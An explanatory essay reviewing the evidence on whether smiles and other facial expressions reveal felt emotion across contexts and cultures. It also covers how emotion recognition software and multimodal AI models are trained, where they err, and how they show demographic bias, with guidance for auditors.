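Timing may help to separate frustrated smiles from delighted ones. *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) found that in still images, frustrated smiles looked much like the delighted smiles participants gave while watching a video of a cute baby. In motion, the delighted smiles often built up gradually, while the frustrated ones appeared and faded quickly. A detector that checks single frames misses this difference. The paper also found that a computer could classify acted expressions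 much more easily than natural ones, so testing a single-frame detector on acted smiles would make it look better than it is.

### Smiles for an audience

Reisenzein and colleagues report that people typically smile and laugh more at something funny when someone else is there, particularly a friend, even if they are no more amused. With other pleasant feelings, having someone else there increased smiling in some experiments and reduced it in others. A developer who knew that a user was with someone would therefore still not know how to adjust a wellbeing score based on smiling.

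Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo winners by Carlos Crivelli, Pilar Carrera and Fernández-Dols. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second made a Duchenne smile, and all eight in the first did so during a social interaction. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did, as one would expect from Fridlund's theory.

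The judo results are limited as evidence about happiness. Some of the other winners may have smiled without raising their cheeks. Nearly all winners are also presumably happy, so there is little variation in happiness to compare with their smiles. Some other field studies did find the predicted expressions, but Barrett and colleagues conclude that such findings do not replicate well.

### The Duchenne smile as a sign of felt happiness

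A developer might try to exclude polite and frustrated smiles by counting only Duchenne smiles, in which the cheeks rise as well as the lip corners. Ekman, Davidson and Friesen (1990), in *The Duchenne smile*, recorded people watching pleasant and unpleasant films alone. Unlike other smiles, Duchenne smiles were more frequent during the pleasant films and were associated with reports of positive emotion.

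*Are Clowns Good for Everyone?* found a similar pattern in hospital patients. Patients who made more Duchenne smiles during a clown's visit found the visit funnier (a correlation of .57) and reported more positive feelings (.46). Patients who made more non-Duchenne smiles enjoyed taking part in the study less (−.62), but a plain smile detector would have counted both kinds together.

Sheldon and colleagues (2021), in *Duchenne Smiles as Honest Signals of Chronic Positive Mood*, argue that Duchenne smiles are honest signals because unhappy people find them difficult to produce. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, a reply in the same journal, re-examines the studies they cite and judges the findings mostly inconclusive, irrelevant, incomplete or misread. It concludes that no single study fully supports the idea that Duchenne smiles serve only to indicate felt positive emotion.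 That standard is demanding, since the smiles could be a useful sign of positive emotion even if they also served other purposes. But the claim that they are hard to fake has its own problems.

In an experiment described by The Psychologist, Sarah Gunnery and her colleagues had 96 students smile into a camera while acting out either real pleasure, such as getting a good exam grade, or fake pleasure at an unwanted gift. Coders found Duchenne smiles in 31% of the real-pleasure scenes and 24% of the fake-pleasure scenes. If the two kinds of scene were equally common, only 56% of the Duchenne smiles would come from real-pleasure scenes. These rates show that people can make a Duchenne smile without having anything to be happy about, but not how often felt happiness raises the cheeks, because the students were acting both times.

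Viewers in the same research tended to judge Duchenne smiles more genuine, largely because crinkled eyes came with a more expressive mouth. Girard, Shandar and colleagues ask in *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile* whether the raised cheeks of a Duchenne smile are an artifact of smile intensity. If they are mostly a by-product of smiling broadly, detecting them adds little to measuring how broad the smile is.

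Counting only Duchenne smiles also misses more happy people. In the joke experiments that Reisenzein and colleagues reviewed, 57% of participants smiled but only 23% made a Duchenne smile. The stricter rule would exclude about 60% of the people who smiled, many of whom presumably liked the joke.

### Professional actors and spontaneous faces

If even skilled performers do not use the predicted expressions, people probably do not normally rely on them to convey emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) examined 604 photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker coming out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. Participants rated the emotions in each scenario without seeing the actor's face, and three experts coded the faces with FACS.

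The researchers scored how closely each pose matched the predicted expression, from 0 for no movements in common to 1 for a perfect match. The median score for happiness was .50, which they class as moderate, and was higher than for most of the 13 emotions. For example, a pose with raised lip corners and parted lips would score .50 against a prediction of raised lip corners and raised cheeks.

They also worked backward from the face to the scenario. On average, 58% of the poses that matched a predicted expression were false positives, meaning that the scenario called for some other emotion. Anger had the lowest rate, at 48%, so at least 48% of happy-looking poses were also false positives. Only 64 of the 604 scenarios were mainly happy, which made the task harder. When other participants saw each face together with its scenario, their ratings correlated more strongly with ratings of the scenario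 alone (median .84) than with ratings of the face alone (.66).

But actors pose for an audience and may not feel what they portray. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) argues that posed faces can show how observers respond to an expression, but not whether people who feel an emotion make that expression or whether observers can tell what somebody feels. If that is right, the actors study shows how experts portray happiness but provides little evidence of how often happy people smile. The same limit applies to much of the research that seems to favour reading emotions from faces. Dawel and colleagues found that two-thirds of the face perception studies published from 2000 to 2020 used one or more of just four sources of mostly posed photographs.

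Neurological disorders can impair posed and spontaneous smiles separately. Some patients can smile on request but do not smile at a pleasant event, and others have the reverse problem. In most people the voluntary and involuntary systems work together, so even a spontaneous smile rarely reflects feeling alone.

Dawel and colleagues recommend that researchers use spontaneous and naturalistic expressions, which are now readily available. But many collections still don't record what the people in them felt, so nobody can use them to calculate how likely happy people are to smile or how likely smiling people are to be happy. A developer could collect that information by asking consenting users how they feel at random moments during ordinary sessions. Some of those moments must be ones when the user isn't smiling, because asking only after smiles would show how many smiling users are happy but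 not how many happy users the camera misses.

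## Testing whether the same expressions mean the same across cultures

A developer could learn what smiles mean among an app's users by asking them at random moments how they feel, but the result might not hold for users in another country. People in the two countries could smile equally often when happy but differ in how often they smile to be polite. A smile would then be weaker evidence of happiness in the country where polite smiles are more common.

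Most cross-cultural research tests how observers interpret facial expressions, not what the people making them feel. Researchers usually show people photographs of faces and ask what the expressions mean. The answers still matter for face scores. If some expressions evolved as signals of emotion, people everywhere should be able to read them, and emotion recognition software commonly learns its labels from observers.

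### Matching faces to stories among the Fore

Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen reported in 1969 that people in both literate and preliterate cultures chose the predicted emotion for photographs of faces, though the literate groups agreed more. But people in literate cultures might have learned one another's expressions from films and magazines. To rule this out, Ekman and Friesen studied the Fore of Papua New Guinea, many of whom had seen few outsiders and no mass media. In their 1971 study, 189 adults and 130 children heard short stories and picked the face that fitted each one from two or three photographs. In the fear story, reproduced in the textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, someone is alone in a house without a knife, axe or bow while a wild pig stands in the doorway. The participants' choices supported the prediction that people everywhere link the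 same faces to the same emotions.

Ekman also asked Fore people to make the faces they would make in situations such as the death of a child, an imminent fight and stepping on a smelly dead pig, according to Paul Ekman's *Universal Facial Expressions* page. Americans identified the poses with high accuracy, according to the review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*. Ekman wrote in *Cross-Cultural Communication Through Nonverbal Behavior* (1972), a final report to the US defence research agency that sponsored the work, that his team had "conclusively settled" the matter. He suggested using the findings to train military personnel who deal with people from other cultures.

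However, the stories gave the Fore a lot of help. The sadness story includes the words "feels very sad", and the anger story also names the emotion. Richard Sorenson, a member of the expedition, later wrote that conversations between translators and participants may have steered the answers toward what the researchers expected.

### How the response format changes the answer

Choosing from a list can produce agreement even among people who don't recognize the emotion. Suppose a participant sees a gasping face and must choose from happy, surprised, afraid, angry, disgusted and sad. If they can tell only that the person feels bad and agitated, that leaves afraid, angry and disgusted, and a guess will be right 33% of the time instead of 17%. If they have already used "angry" for an earlier face and avoid repeating it, the figure rises to 50%.

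Matching tasks inflate scores most for smiles, because a smile is usually the only pleasant face in the set. Anyone who can tell pleasant from unpleasant will match it to happiness every time, so a perfect score doesn't show that the participant saw happiness rather than amusement, pride or a wish to be friendly.

In free labelling, participants describe each face in their own words. This removes the clues but makes the answers harder to score, because a researcher has to decide whether "eating delicious food" counts as happiness. When Sorenson used this method in remote societies, he did not find the universal pattern. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* describes two later studies in northern Tanzania that also found little evidence of it. Many Hadza participants named an action, such as looking or smelling, rather than a feeling.

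Supporters of universality point to studies in which cultures still agreed under free labelling. Ekman (1993) cites work by Carroll Izard in which literate cultures agreed about most emotions when people chose their own words. Ekman and Keltner, in *Darwin’s Claim of Universals in Facial Expression Not Challenged*, add a study that compared free descriptions in rural India and the United States and found clear agreement. The negative results come mostly from more isolated societies, where participants are less likely to have picked up Western expressions but more likely to find the researchers' questions strange.

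### The Trobriand studies

In *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies*, Carlos Crivelli, Sergio Jarillo and colleagues tried to reduce that strangeness. Crivelli and Jarillo spent months in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea and learned the local language, Kilivila, so that they could run the task without translators. They showed 68 children and adolescents six photographs, including a neutral face, and asked them to touch the person who felt a particular emotion. Each participant heard only one emotion word, so they could not choose by elimination, and chose once from photographs of a male and once from photographs of a female. Spanish children chose the predicted face 93% of the time and Trobrianders 32%.

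The pair repeated the test with 36 children and adolescents on Matemo Island in Mozambique. The participants matched smiles to happiness in 56% of trials and the other faces to the predicted emotions in 22% to 53%. Showing video clips instead of photographs made no difference.

*The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society* (Crivelli, Russell and colleagues, 2016) reports a separate Trobriand study in which 36 adolescents chose the face for each of the five emotions. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the prediction.

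| Emotion and predicted face | Spanish children (113) | Trobrianders, one word each (68) | Trobrianders, all five words (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness: smiling | 100 | 58 | 100 |
| Sadness: pouting | 98 | 46 | 53 |
| Fear: gasping | 93 | 31 | 39 |
| Disgust: nose scrunching | 83 | 25 | 22 |
| Anger: scowling | 91 | 7 | 6 |

When asked to choose a face for anger, the adolescents in the second Trobriand study most often chose the gasping face (56%), which Western observers usually read as fear. Another 36 matched faces to social motives, and 69% of them chose the gasping face for a threat. Crivelli and colleagues then asked new groups which person was about to attack. Of 58 Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face, while 58 Spanish adolescents most often chose the scowl (47%). Software that labelled the gasping face "fear" would give it nearly the opposite of the meaning a Trobriand observer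 sees in it.

Suttie (2017) reports objections from two psychologists, Jessica Tracy and Disa Sauter. Sauter is concerned that Crivelli's results are inconsistent from one paper to the next. The results for the gasping face partly support her concern, because in the study with one word per child, Trobrianders chose it about equally often for anger, fear and disgust. But the two Trobriand columns in the table differ by at most eight points for every emotion except happiness, where they differ by 42. The lower happiness figure comes from only 13 children making two choices each, and they picked the neutral face in 23% of those choices. Neither figure reliably estimates how often Trobrianders connect smiles with happiness, though in both studies they chose the smile for happiness more often than any other face.

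Tracy thinks the large number of studies with similar results shows that something about emotional expression is universal. Her own work in Burkina Faso found 84% agreement for happiness but only 30% for fear and 33% for anger. All three rates are above the 12.5% expected from guessing, which supports her claim, but 30% agreement would be of little use to a developer who needed to recognize fear.

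### Sorting faces without words

In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) had people sort 36 photographs of faces into their own groups. The participants were 54 Himba, a herding people in northwestern Namibia, and 68 Americans at a Boston science museum. The photographs showed six African American posers, each expressing anger, fear, sadness, disgust and happiness and holding a neutral face. Some participants made as many piles as they needed so that everyone in a pile felt the same emotion. The others first heard six emotion words in their own language and were reminded of them as they sorted.

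Without the words, the Himba grouped the smiling faces together and the wide-eyed faces together, but mixed up the scowling, pouting and nose-wrinkled ones. The Americans also separated the scowls, but they put pouts and wrinkled noses together until they heard the words, when they sorted the faces into all six expected groups. The Himba still had clear groups only for smiles and wide eyes after hearing the words.

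Gendron and colleagues also scored how consistently each participant kept faces of one intended emotion together. The Americans averaged 67% and the Himba 50%. Hearing the emotion words raised the score by only about four points across both cultures, which could be chance. The evidence that words shape how people see faces therefore rests more on which faces participants grouped together than on this score.

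Participants also described each pile. Himba participants used an average of 2.4 action descriptions, such as laughing or looking at something, and 0.8 emotion words. Americans averaged 0.8 action descriptions and 4.5 emotion words. Gendron and colleagues conclude that the Himba perceived the faces as behaviours and the Americans perceived them as mental states. The descriptions fit this conclusion, but someone who calls a face "laughing" may also assume that the person is amused.

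A further analysis gives less evidence of a difference between the groups than it first seems to. Ratings of how much each face appeared to be doing things such as smiling or looking explained most of how both groups arranged the photographs in the free sort. Adding emotion ratings improved the explanation by a statistically reliable amount only for the Americans, but the improvements were similar in size, at 6 to 12 percentage points for the Himba and 2 to 11 for the Americans.

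### Whether sorting and matching test the same claim

Steven Byrnes thinks both camps are attacking positions that few people hold. In his post on Barrett and Ekman, he argues that the two methods test different claims. A researcher who tells stories about anger is teaching the participant the concept, so a correct choice doesn't show that the participant already had it. But if facial expressions were arbitrary local customs, the participant would do no better than chance. Story matching is therefore a good test of whether expressions and emotions are linked at all across cultures, but a bad test of whether everyone has the same emotion categories.

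Byrnes's main point about sorting is that two peoples could make the same faces in the same situations and still group photographs differently, just as one person might arrange books by subject and another by size. He also points out that people who get no instructions may not pay attention to expressions at all. This second point doesn't apply to the Himba study, because Gendron and colleagues asked for piles based on feelings and repeated the instruction to anyone who seemed to be sorting by the poser's identity. The main point does apply. The Himba results count against a shared set of six categories, but they are compatible with a worldwide link between smiling and pleasure.

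Ekman and Keltner object instead that Darwin claimed universality only for certain expressions, and they suppose that Barrett's evidence concerns others. But the choice of faces can't easily explain why the Himba and Trobriand results differ from earlier ones. The posers in the Himba study portrayed emotions from Ekman's own list, and American raters recognized the intended emotion in nearly all the photographs. The Trobriand studies, published two years after Ekman and Keltner's reply, also used standard posed expressions.

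Observers from different cultures seem to agree more about valence than about named emotions. *Recognizing spontaneous facial expressions of emotion in a small-scale society* (2017) tested 32 Trobriand adolescents on five spontaneous Fore expressions that Ekman had photographed and labelled. The Trobrianders mostly agreed with Americans about how pleasant and how stirred up the people looked, but not about which emotions they showed. This favours a product that estimates only whether users feel good or bad over one that reports fear or disgust. However, the study measured agreement between two groups of observers, and the people in the photographs may have felt something else.

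### Sixteen expressions in six million videos

Researchers can record what people do instead of asking observers in each culture. Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used neural networks to look for 16 kinds of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. The expression network was trained on faces that English speakers had rated using labels such as awe, contentment and triumph. The researchers then calculated which expressions occurred more often in each of thousands of contexts, such as weddings and sporting competitions. Each expression had its own set of associated contexts, and 12 world regions shared 70% of the variation in these associations.

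That figure doesn't mean that 70% of wedding guests smile or that a smile indicates happiness correctly 70% of the time. Suppose that in one region 8% of faces are smiling at weddings and 4% in other settings, while in another region the figures are 20% and 10%. Smiling is twice as common at weddings in both regions, so the association is preserved in that sense. But most guests aren't smiling in either region, and a given number of smiles would mean something quite different in each.

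The study is good evidence that people in much of the world make similar expressions in similar contexts, and it draws on far more varied behaviour than any set of posed photographs. But it doesn't record what the people in the videos felt. Wedding guests may smile because they are happy, because a photographer told them to, or because people are expected to smile at weddings. Their smiles are compatible with all three theories of expression. People also choose which moments to film and post, so the videos presumably overrepresent some kinds of moment.

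MindBlog (2020) objects that the study used emotion categories defined in English and covered only "the modern world", so it doesn't contradict Barrett's view that emotions lack universal facial fingerprints. The main finding depends less on the English labels than this objection suggests, because the pattern labeled "triumph" would have appeared in the same contexts if Cowen and Keltner had called it "pattern 12".

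The raters' concepts have a larger effect on what the network can find. It detects only the 16 patterns that English speakers could distinguish and name. If people in one region had an expression of their own, the network would either miss it or assign it to the nearest of the 16. The 70% therefore measures how widely these patterns are shared, and is little guide to how much facial behaviour is local.

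Regions also differed in how often each expression appeared, depending on which contexts were most prominent there. A developer who ranked countries' wellbeing by the number of smiles in their videos might instead be measuring how many wedding videos people upload.

### Japanese volunteers acting out six emotions

Sato, Hyniewska and colleagues (2019), in *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, tested whether ordinary people produce the expressions that basic emotion theory predicts. They asked 65 Japanese volunteers to show the face they would normally make in six situations, such as receiving a present they had long wanted (happiness) or having the lights go out while they were alone at night (fear). The volunteers then copied photographs of the predicted expressions. FaceReader, a commercial program trained on such expressions, scored each face for six emotions and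 neutrality.

When the volunteers copied the photographs, the intended emotion scored highest for all six, but when they acted out the situations, it clearly scored highest only for happiness and surprise. Angry and sad faces scored about as high for neutrality as for the intended emotion. Disgusted faces scored higher for anger than for disgust, and fearful faces scored higher for neutrality than for fear. The volunteers had no trouble copying the photographs, so an inability to make the movements can't explain the result.

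Even the happy faces were weaker than the copies, with less pull at the lip corners and less parting of the lips. A program that used the smile in the photograph as its standard would underrate them.

The volunteers made different faces for different situations, and only anger and disgust were hard to tell apart by individual facial movements. FaceReader's emotion categories captured only part of the information in their faces. Sato and colleagues warn that software built on the standard theory may misjudge how people feel.

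The volunteers were still acting. They practised while watching themselves on a screen, knew that a camera was recording them and had an experimenter in the room. The study did not measure what they felt. It also does not show that Japanese people are unusual, since it had no comparison group and earlier studies with Canadian, Italian and German participants also found only partial matches. For an evaluator, the study is useful because it shows that a program can score perfectly on faces that people copy from photographs and then fail on the faces the same people choose to make, a difference that a demonstration could easily hide.

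### What to demand before using a face score in a new population

An evaluator should ask for a test in which people from the new population report how they feel at random moments while the software scores their faces. A vendor might instead offer agreement among local annotators, but that would only show how local people interpret the faces. It might not show even that if the annotators chose from a short list with one pleasant option.

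The sample also has to be large enough. If users report feeling happy in 70% of the moments when they smile and in 65% of all moments, 200 independent smiling moments would give the 70% a margin of error of about six points, so the five-point difference could easily be due to chance. Two hundred moments from ten people would give an even less precise estimate, because each person's habits would affect many of the moments.

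Researchers also need to adapt the wording of the question to the local language. Crivelli and Jarillo found no single Kilivila word for surprise, and Ekman had found none for disgust in the Fore language. Asking how pleasant or unpleasant people feel avoids some of these problems.

The evaluator should also ask human FACS coders to check a sample of the recordings. If a score does badly, the software may be missing the movements, perhaps because it works less well on some skin colours, or it may be detecting them correctly in a population where they mean something else. More training images could help the software detect movements it misses, but would not fix a difference in meaning.

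Developers shouldn't use raw expression scores to compare populations. Sato and colleagues cite research in which Eastern participants moved their faces less than Western ones, so a ranking by average smile would partly measure expressiveness. Comparing each user with their own usual expression reduces this problem, but the developer still has to show that changes from that baseline match changes in reported feeling. Without such data from the new population, asking users how they feel would be safer than measuring their expressions.

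## Auditing emotion recognition software

An evaluator has to know how the software turns a picture into a score, and what its developers compared that score with, to tell whether the score fails because the software misreads expressions or because expressions are a poor measure of wellbeing.

### From a video frame to a score

FaceReader, which Sato and colleagues tried on Japanese volunteers, is typical of emotion recognition software. Noldus' *FaceReader methodology note* describes how it works. One neural network finds the face in the frame, and another places almost 500 key points on it. A further network, which Noldus trained on more than 100,000 human-annotated images, scores the face from 0 to 1 for happy, sad, angry, surprised, scared, disgusted and neutral. It can also score 20 action units. The emotion scores come directly from the pixels rather than the action units, so the program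 could measure a movement correctly and still attach the wrong emotion to it.

FaceReader then calculates valence by subtracting the strongest negative score from the score for happy. If happy is 0.8 and the highest negative score is 0.3, for scared, valence is 0.5. Surprise doesn't count because it can be pleasant or unpleasant. Since happy is the only positive term, a user who feels relieved or grateful without smiling will score around zero at best.

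Some people look slightly angry or sad when their faces are at rest. FaceReader can correct for this by taking a picture of the person's neutral face and counting an emotion such as anger only when it exceeds the level in that picture. It can also use the person's average expression during the session as a running baseline. The running baseline suits a researcher who wants to compare reactions to two adverts. In a product meant to track wellbeing, it would hide part of what the developer wants to know, because the baseline of someone who smiled all evening would gradually come to include the smile.

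The last step is to turn many frames into one number. The face model described in Hume AI's *Facial expression* processes three frames a second by default, which produces 1,800 sets of scores in ten minutes. It ignores faces less than 60 pixels across and those detected with less than 99% confidence, so the average leaves out moments when a user turns away in annoyance.

Küster, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* that there was no established standard for combining the scores. The choice of method can reverse a result. For example, one viewer might laugh for six seconds of a one-minute video, scoring 0.9, and score zero for the rest, while another smiles faintly throughout and scores 0.2. The first viewer has the higher peak but the lower average (0.09 against 0.2). A developer who tries both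 methods and reports the more flattering result hasn't validated the software.

### Where the labels come from

The network is trained on faces already labelled with emotions. In early collections, researchers instructed people to make particular expressions and used the instruction as the label. Later collections used pictures of people who had not been instructed, so researchers asked several annotators what each face showed and commonly went with the majority, as Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti (2026) explain in *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild*. They compare the task to labelling a cyan object when the only choices are green and blue. In AffectNet, a very large collection of faces from internet searches, annotators agreed only about 60% of the time.

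Neither kind of label records what the person felt. When a vendor reports 90% accuracy, it usually means the software gave the same answer as the annotators for 90% of the pictures.

The invented viewer from the earlier example shows how little this implies. She was happy in 140 of the 200 moments when she smiled and in 260 of the 800 when she didn't. Suppose annotators call every smile happy and every other face not happy. They will be right about her feelings in 680 of the 1,000 moments, and so will software that agrees with them perfectly. Software that agrees with them 90% of the time could be right in 58% to 78% of moments, depending on whether its disagreements correct the annotators' mistakes or add new ones. If she smiled equally often whether or not she was happy, her smiles would carry no information about her happiness, but the software could still agree with the annotators 90%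 of the time.

An auditor can check whether software such as Hume AI's predicts raters well, but that leaves open whether the raters were right.

### Posed faces and racial differences

The image collections AffectNet and the smaller RAF-DB are supposed to contain faces "in the wild" rather than studio performances. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) examined about 380 images from each and judged that 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample were posed. They drew equal numbers from each emotion category, so the percentages don't apply directly to the full collections, which contain a much larger share of happy faces.

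They counted an image as posed if it showed a recognizable actor in a film scene, had a plain studio background, or showed someone looking straight into the camera under artificial light. These signs are reasonable, but their rule for smiles is weaker. It treats a smile without raised cheeks as posed, although raised cheeks, the mark of a Duchenne smile, are an unreliable sign of felt enjoyment. The true share of posed images could be some way from 46.5%, but it is clearly too large for a developer to assume that a model trained on these pictures has learned from everyday faces.

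Küster and colleagues report that commercial programs typically recognized 70–90% of posed expressions, depending on the emotion. When participants reacted spontaneously to emotional pictures, two such programs distinguished pleasant from unpleasant reactions barely better than chance. The participants' faces may have shown very little, so the software isn't necessarily at fault.

Khan and Stinson also ran two models, one trained on each collection, on photographs of people whom observers had classified into seven racial groups. Of the white people whom the models labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, 23.4% were smiling, compared with 33% of Black people, 35.2% of Indian people, 35.6% of East Asian people and 37.7% of Southeast Asian people with these labels. The differences from white people were smaller for Latino and Middle Eastern people and could have been due to chance. But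 the models also gave negative labels to neutral faces, and that share was higher for all six other groups than for white people.

These figures are shares of each group's negative labels, so they depend partly on how many people in each group were smiling. They don't mean that the models gave a negative label to 33% of smiling Black people. Suppose a model gives a negative label to 5% of smiling faces and 30% of other faces, whatever the person's race. If half the people in one group are smiling, smiles will make up 14% of that group's negative labels. If 70% are smiling in another group, the share will be 28%, although the model treats both groups identically. Khan and Stinson's results are a good reason to suspect racial bias, but a buyer should also ask how often the software misses a real smile in each group, which they don't report.

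### Accuracy on unfamiliar pictures

Developers usually test a model on pictures they held back from its training collection. Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, trained three leading models on each of three collections and tested every version on all three collections. The table gives the accuracy of POSTER++, the best of the three models, on seven categories (six emotions and neutral).

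| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67% | 75% | 54% |
| RAF-DB | 49% | 92% | 52% |
| ExpW | 42% | 77% | 73% |

On every collection, the version of POSTER++ trained on that collection did best. A developer could advertise the 92% that the RAF-DB version scored on RAF-DB, but its score falls to about half on either of the other collections. Another model, DAN, scored 76% on RAF-DB but 37% on ExpW when Jamróz and colleagues tested it. The version of POSTER++ trained on AffectNet scored higher on RAF-DB than on AffectNet, because RAF-DB is easier, but it was still 17 points behind the version trained on RAF-DB.

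Part of the loss comes from differences between the annotators. ExpW's annotators labelled many faces neutral, and a model trained on ExpW did the same on AffectNet. Such a model may measure facial movements well but have learned a different convention for naming them.

Overall accuracy also hides poor results for rare emotions. POSTER++ was 73% accurate on ExpW, but its macro-averaged F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights every category equally, was only 0.50. All three collections contain more happy faces than any other kind, and the models recognized happy faces more accurately than fearful, sad or disgusted ones. A product that only detects smiles should therefore lose less accuracy on new pictures than these averages suggest, while one that detects distress could lose more.

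### Agreement with people and repeatability

*Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor* (Amano, 2026) found that the commercial program did well with smiles but badly with unhappy faces. Forty healthy Japanese adults aged 18 to 30 held a positive, a neutral and a negative expression for 30 seconds each, and repeated them half an hour later. Amano measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

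| | Agreement with the expression requested | Agreement between the two sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or neutral | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Negative or neutral | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| All three together | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The 0.15 is so low that it could be due to chance. The test may have made the software look somewhat worse than it is, because people who hold a frown for 30 seconds tire and relax towards neutral, and they may not have made the same frown the second time. In other ways the test was easy, because participants posed in good conditions, one expression at a time, and the software did not have to detect a worried user trying to look calm.

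The participants and a researcher also judged whether the software's answers were right. By this measure the software looks better on negative expressions, since participants agreed with it on 85% of them and the researcher on 70%. But they saw the software's answer before judging it, and the researcher knew what each person had been told to express. Kappa is more trustworthy because it compares the software's output directly with the expression each person was asked to make.

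For a system that optimizes users' feelings, this pattern of errors matters more than average accuracy. If the software recognizes smiles but mistakes unhappy faces for neutral ones, a system that changes course only when measured valence turns negative will often fail to react to a miserable user.

The Kokoro test still used the instructed expression as the right answer. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) used the users' own judgments instead. Forty people each had six conversations about recipes with a robot that sometimes interrupted, gave too much or too little information, or said something irrelevant. After replying to each of the robot's remarks, they pressed a button to say whether it had made a mistake. The researchers trained models to predict the button presses from video of the users' faces.

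None of the models beat chance. The best had an AUC of 0.48, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same design reached 0.78 on short online clips of people looking obviously confused, so it could detect visible confusion. Seventeen people who watched 20 of the robot exchanges without sound did little better. They were right 56% of the time, while always answering "no mistake" would have been right 70% of the time. Their answers agreed with one another no more than random answers would have.

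Users who noticed a mistake apparently didn't often show it on their faces, so better face-reading software would probably not have helped much. They may have shown it less because they had a button to press, or because the robot never reacted to their expressions. Noticing a mistake is also not the same as being in a bad mood. Even so, developers should run this kind of test.

### Skin colour, sex, age and disability

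In an early audit of commercial software, Lauren Rhue (2018) ran photographs of professional basketball players through Microsoft's Face API and Face++. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. Face++ rated Black players angrier even when they smiled as much as white players. Microsoft's service rated them more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as smiles grew wider. Khan and Stinson point out that the test used a small set of pictures and only two racial categories.

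In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw emotion labels from its face analysis service, along with estimates of age, gender and smiling. It cited the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are and doubts about whether inferring emotion from faces works across regions and groups. Developers can still get emotion labels elsewhere, including from general-purpose AI models that accept images.

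Among more recent classifiers, *Faces of Fairness* (2025) found that race was the largest source of bias on average and age was generally the smallest. Differences between men and women were largest for ViT and CLIP, which are built on the transformer design used in most current AI systems. Older designs such as ResNet had the least bias overall, so newer models aren't necessarily fairer. These rankings average four measures of fairness. One of them, demographic parity, compares how often each group receives a label, whether or not the label is correct, so it would show a difference even if one group simply smiled more in the photographs.

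Audits of multimodal models, which process pictures as well as text, have mostly looked at accuracy. eMHIC's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* reports that GPT-4o identified the intended emotion in 86% of the faces in NimStim, a set of posed photographs, against 84% for Gemini 2.0 Experimental and 74% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Reading Smiles* (Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 3,500 AffectNet pictures. The best, GPT-4o-mini, matched only 53% of the labels. It is a smaller version of GPT-4o, so the drop isn't due only to harder pictures.

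Tsangko and colleagues focused mainly on visible teeth. People showed their teeth in 378 of the 500 pictures labelled happy but in only 112 of the 500 labelled neutral, so a model could score well by treating teeth as a sign of happiness. GPT-4o-mini performed better when teeth were visible. When it wrongly reported visible teeth, it classified most of the faces as happy, including every face labelled surprised. A wellbeing product with this bias would miss people who smile with their mouths closed and might count some grimaces as joy.

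The model also described each face, and its descriptions of the eyebrows, mouth and teeth accounted for 72% of the variation in its own valence ratings. I would give this less weight because the prompt included a sample answer in which a happy face had visible teeth, raised eyebrows and a valence of 0.85. The researchers may have taught the model some of the pattern they then found.

*Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) found systematic, though sometimes modest, gender differences in how accurately such models rated the intensity of emotions in video. All the models did comparatively poorly on recordings of real parliamentary speeches. The trouble with negative emotion may also extend beyond the face. In *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, the best of three Gemini models recognized positive gestures better than people did (85% against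 76%) but negative ones much worse (59% against 77%). Companies replace these models quickly, so an audit has to use the exact version the product runs.

There is much less evidence on disability. Amano excluded anyone with a disorder of the facial nerves or muscles, and says facial palsy and wrinkles might affect the results in other groups. Someone with paralysis on one side of the face may smile with only one corner of the mouth, and someone with Parkinson's disease may hardly move their face when delighted. Calibration can stop the software from classifying a drooping mouth as sadness, but it can't help it detect a smile that the muscles don't make. FaceReader measures some movements separately on the left and right, which might help with one-sided paralysis. Until a vendor has tested the software on people with these conditions, a product shouldn't treat their low scores as evidence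 of how they feel.

### How a five-point gap changes who counts as satisfied

Suppose an app shows ten videos to 1,000 users in each of two groups. Every user smiles at six of the videos. The app counts a user as satisfied if it detects a smile at five or more. It never mistakes a straight face for a smile, but it detects 90% of the smiles in group A and 85% of those in group B.

A user in either group counts as satisfied only if the app misses no more than one of the six smiles. The chance of that is p⁶ + 6p⁵(1 − p), where p is the detection rate. This comes to 89% in group A and 78% in group B:

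| | Smiles detected | Counted as satisfied | Counted as dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 886 | 114 |
| Group B | 85% | 776 | 224 |

The two groups behaved identically, but group B appears to have about twice as many dissatisfied users. A report that the detector was "87.5% accurate on smiles" would not show this difference. The calculation assumes that the app misses smiles at random. If it kept missing the same people's smiles, perhaps because of poor cameras or thick beards, those people would look dissatisfied every time.

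The gap would also affect which videos everyone sees. If the app promotes the videos with the most detected smiles, a video that group B loves needs about 6% more real smiles to rank as high as one that group A loves.

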